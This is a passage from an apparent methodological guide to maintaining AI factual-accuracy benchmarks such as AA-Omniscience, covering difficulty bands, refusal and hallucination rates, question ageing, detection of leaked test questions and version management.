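| 0.2 to 0.8 | 250 | 30% | 250 | 20% |
| Above 0.8 | 600 | 1% | 150 | 1% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 19% | 1,000 | 41% |

Within the lower two bands, the weak model declines less often, including on the questions it nearly always gets wrong. It looks more cautious overall, declining more than twice as often, only because so many of its questions are in the lowest band. If average success rates in the three bands are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the two models' hallucination rates are 46% and 45%, which do not show the difference in how often they decline within each band.

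Readers can also use such a table to predict results on a different mix of questions. With equal numbers of questions in each band, the strong model would decline 34% and the weak one 27%. This assumes that the models behave the same way within a band when the questions change, which is more plausible if the bands are narrow, so five bands are better than three if each contains enough questions.

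The same layout works for stated confidence. For each band, the evaluator reports average confidence next to accuracy on fresh answers. If a model's average confidence is 85% in the middle band and 90% in the top one, its confidence falls too little on questions it answers less reliably, a problem that its overall average might conceal.

### How quickly a question set ages

A question set that suits today's models may not suit next year's. The best accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience was 39% at launch. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro scored 14 points higher than Grok 4, one of the two previous leaders, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-5.5 reached 57% in April 2026. The best result on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was 65% by August and 67% by September.

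A rise from 39% to 67% multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 3.2. If the odds on every question grew by that factor, a question with a success rate of 0.5 on the leading model of November 2025 would have a rate of 0.76 on the leading model ten months later. Questions that started above 0.56 would rise past 0.8 and leave the boundary band, and those that started between 0.07 and 0.2 would enter it. Real changes are less even, because some questions get much easier and others get harder. An evaluator can still expect to replace a large part of a boundary set within a year, and should keep questions that are too hard today to use later.

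Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience to version 1.1 in October 2026 because the question set was ageing, and cut it from 6,000 to 3,000 questions. Besides removing easy questions and making the corrections mentioned earlier, it took out the 600 questions it had published and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, although Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46.

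Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals. If the evaluator removes 20 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because the denominator doesn't include right answers.

A change of grader can also look like a change in the models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, scores across the affected tests rose slightly, although the rankings stayed largely the same. An evaluator who stores every answer can regrade the old ones with the new grader to see how much of a rise comes from the grader.

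### Finding leaked questions

Test questions can leak into training data, and a model may then recall the test instead of the fact. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on *SimpleQA Verified*, whose questions and answers are public.

One defence is to publish only a sample of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) released a tenth of the AA-Omniscience questions at launch and kept the rest private. A model that has trained on the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models and found an average difference of −0.2 points, with a correlation of 0.991 between the two scores. But it made this comparison at release, before models could have trained on the new public sample, so the result is best read as a baseline showing that the public and private questions are about equally hard. A gap that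 appears later would suggest that models have trained on the public questions.

The evaluator should examine the gap between public and private scores for each model, because one contaminated model among 86 would barely move the average or the correlation. A small public sample makes this difficult. With 300 public questions and 2,700 private ones, the gap for one model has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so only gaps of about nine points or more can be distinguished from chance.

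Errors in the answer key offer a more specific test. SimpleQA Verified gives Lilongwe's longitude as its latitude. A model that repeats this error may have learned it from the test, since no reliable atlas would contain it. One match could come from confusing latitude with longitude, but matches on several unrelated errors would be hard to explain unless the model had seen the test. Evaluators who correct a published key should therefore keep a list of its wrong answers.

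A third method is to write new questions from the same sources, with the same topics and types of answer, and compare scores on the two sets. A model should do about as well on the new questions unless it has learned the original test rather than the facts. Other models need to answer both sets too, to check whether the new questions are harder.

### A routine for keeping a set current

These checks fit into a routine that an evaluator can repeat for every major new model:

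1. **Guessing run.** Repeat the two-stage pilot on the new model with an instruction to guess, and count how many questions fall in each success-rate band.
2. **Leak check.** Compare the model's results on public and private questions and look for copied errors. Remove suspect questions before measuring confidence.
3. **Retirement.** Remove a question only when several models from different developers get it right every time. For CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis formed a harder subset by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A question on which all seven models have a success rate of 0.8 would pass 35 attempts in a row less than once in 2,000 times, so this rule rarely discards boundary questions. A single model with the same success rate would pass five attempts 33% of the time.
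4. **Replacement.** When a band has too few questions left for a calibration check, fill it from the reserve of harder questions or write new ones. Match the topic and answer type of those removed, and pilot the new questions in the same way.
5. **Overlap.** Run at least half a dozen models on both the old and the new version, with the same prompt and grader. The differences show how much the change of questions moves each measure. Keep about 200 questions in every version, including some easy ones, so that older and newer models always have some questions in common.

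The evaluator should number each version of the question set and never combine scores from different versions in one ranking. If an older model is no longer available, the only fair way to compare it with a new one is to use its stored answers to the questions the versions share.
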